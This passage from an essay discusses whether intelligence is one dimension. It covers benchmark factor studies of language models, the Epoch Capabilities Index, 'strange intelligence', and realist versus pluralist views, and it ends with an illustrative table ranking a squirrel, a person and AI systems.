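Researchers have looked for a similar pattern in AI models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found strong evidence of a general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The two studies used different models, tests and methods,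 so the number of factors may depend partly on these choices.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a single dimension to compare models that had not taken the same tests. Their formula resembles the one for Elo ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 1 and the model's capability is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73 per cent. Models that take several benchmarks link them, much as a visiting player can link the ratings of two chess clubs. An old model and a new one can therefore be placed on the same scale even if the old model's tests have become too easy for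 the new one.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The index summarises general progress well, but it has the same weakness as a single chess rating. The formula implies that a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. If one model is better at programming and another at interpreting pictures, the index still ranks one above the other, and the order may depend on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes.

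Models do differ in this way. In the Epoch article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) found that the most important dimension after general capability separated Anthropic's Claude models from many others. Models that scored high on this dimension were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics than their general capability would suggest.

Newer models are uneven too. GPT-5.6 Sol can complete many software tasks that take a person hours, yet its chess rating is far below a typical grandmaster's. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher chess rating than Sol but scored lower on the concepts in its explanations.

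### Why a new kind of system may break the pattern

A correlation describes the agents that researchers tested, and most of the language models in these studies use similar neural networks and learn from similar text. Developers also improve many abilities at once by using more computing power. Burnham asks whether scores rise together because skills carry over from one task to another, or because developers work on all the benchmarks at the same time. If the second explanation is right, a company that concentrated on one skill could produce a model with a very different profile of scores.

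Adding a single agent can reverse the correlation between abilities in two domains. In an invented example, four language models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 at chess and 2, 3, 4 and 5 at medicine, so the correlation is perfect. Including a chess engine that scores 10 at chess and 0 at medicine changes the correlation to −0.59, even though the language models' scores stay the same. Anyone who used the original pattern to predict the engine's medical ability would have been badly wrong.

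Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the same point about intelligence tests. In people, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go with broader abilities, but that is evidence about "one species". A language model that scores above the human average may lack many of those abilities. A single failure is equally poor evidence of a general lack of ability. Image-recognition programs can identify objects in a huge range of pictures and still mistake a slightly altered image for something absurd. People also make mistakes that would look ridiculous to a different kind of mind, for example with optical illusions.

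Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a pattern of unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses "strange intelligence". It can also occur within a domain, as KataGo's weakness with rings of stones showed.

### Is intelligence one dimension?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is close to dominance, but it allows a few exceptions and leaves out domains that nobody cares about. It therefore doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, illustrates the definition with an imaginary system that is ahead of humans in 17 of 20 domains. He contrasts this with a "savant", such as a pocket calculator, which is ahead in only one or a few.

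Sotos argues that savants deserve more attention than superintelligences, because a person with the right savant can already do great harm. In his picture, a person working with such a program is at least as capable as an unaided person in every domain and far more capable in two. This is dominance only if the person knows when to follow the program's advice, and people often don't.

Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is much stronger than the claim that intelligence has more than one dimension. To establish it, he would have to show that no machine could outperform humans in all the domains that matter, or outperform them by enough in most of those domains to make up for the rest.

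Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully that any single scale is arbitrary. To give an agent an overall score, somebody would have to list the types of task, weight them, measure the agent's performance on each and combine the results, perhaps with a penalty for being very bad at something important. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would give a very different result. They also conclude that the usual choice of tasks favours what humans happen to be good at. Humans would score poorly on echolocation, for example, while dolphins would score well.

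They nevertheless accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible measures rank two agents the same way, people can rank them without choosing one measure, so the argument against a single scale does not rule out such comparisons.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that a machine with a mixture of great strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than one that can outperform us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They expect us to remain better at some things as long as machines work differently from us. A different design is a good reason to expect uneven abilities, but even the machine's weakest abilities could exceed ours. Chess engines work very differently from people but still play far better in nearly every ordinary position.

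In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace disputes like this to two views that researchers seldom state openly. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal process that science can discover, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many processes of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

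Pluralists and realists disagree about navigation, for example. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which direction. This works in an empty landscape but would fail in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no method is best in all settings. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "planning a route" is a human description of what the ant does, and that the ant has no such problem.

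Realists have to explain why we should believe in one universal process when the best-known attempt to measure it, Legg and Hutter's, depends so heavily on the choice of reference machine. For pluralists, any species that survives has an intelligence suited to its own setting, but Oldenburg and colleagues point out that the word "intelligence" then no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists could instead ask how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to others.

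Many useful comparisons don't depend on either view. A hospital can test whether one program diagnoses more patients correctly than another without deciding whether the programs share a universal process. Oldenburg and colleagues list claims such as "more intelligent at a particular task" as a position between the two views. The dispute matters more when someone uses results in several domains to predict performance in a new one. A realist will see rising scores on many benchmarks as a sign of growing general intelligence, while a pluralist may see only that developers have become good at raising them.

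### People and squirrels

When Humman says that intelligence is not a single line, Tessa asks whether there is "no sense in which you're smarter than a squirrel". She thinks almost any such argument against machines being smarter than people would also prove that people are no smarter than squirrels. Since people plainly are smarter, the argument must be faulty.

Humman replies that language and abstract thought put humans in the highest possible tier. He credits the novelist Greg Egan with the idea that a mind able to simulate any other process is already as intelligent as possible. Tessa answers that a vacuum-tube computer from 1945 could also do this in principle, given enough memory and time. Someone with a pen, paper and endless patience could work through every calculation in a language model without understanding what the model was doing.

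Her squirrel argument works against Kelly's claim. If the many dimensions of intelligence made "smarter than" meaningless, we couldn't say that people are smarter than squirrels. A thorough pluralist could accept this and say that squirrels are good at different things. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that remembers where it has hidden thousands of seeds, would beat most people at that task. But few people who doubt superintelligence want to give up the claim that people are smarter than squirrels.

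A moderate pluralist holds that some pairs of agents can be ranked and others cannot. The invented marks below illustrate this. Suppose everyone agrees that no domain should count more than twice as much as any other, but they disagree about the exact weights.

| Domain | Squirrel | Person | Present-day AI system | Imagined future system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
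| Planning over years | 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Climbing trees | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The person ranks above the squirrel under all the permitted weights, despite being worse at climbing. Even if climbing counts double, the person leads by 26 marks to 19. The squirrel would lead only if climbing counted more than 3.4 times as much as each of the other domains. Neither the person nor the present-day system ranks above the other under all the permitted weights. The system leads by 36 to 33 if medicine and mathematics count double, but the person leads by 33 to 24 if planning and climbing do.

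So the squirrel argument does not refute the moderate view. Someone can say without contradiction that people are smarter than squirrels and that there is no fact about whether a person or a present-day AI system is smarter overall.

But the moderate view also does not rule out that people will one day be clearly outranked. The imagined future system ranks above the person under all the permitted weights, even though it is worse at climbing trees. Tessa gives some reasons to think such a system could be built. The width of a mother's hips limits the size of a human brain, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a machine could fill a large building and use far more power. It might also read the whole scientific literature in an hour and share what it learned among a thousand copies. These advantages make a large gap plausible, but they do not show in which domains it would appear.
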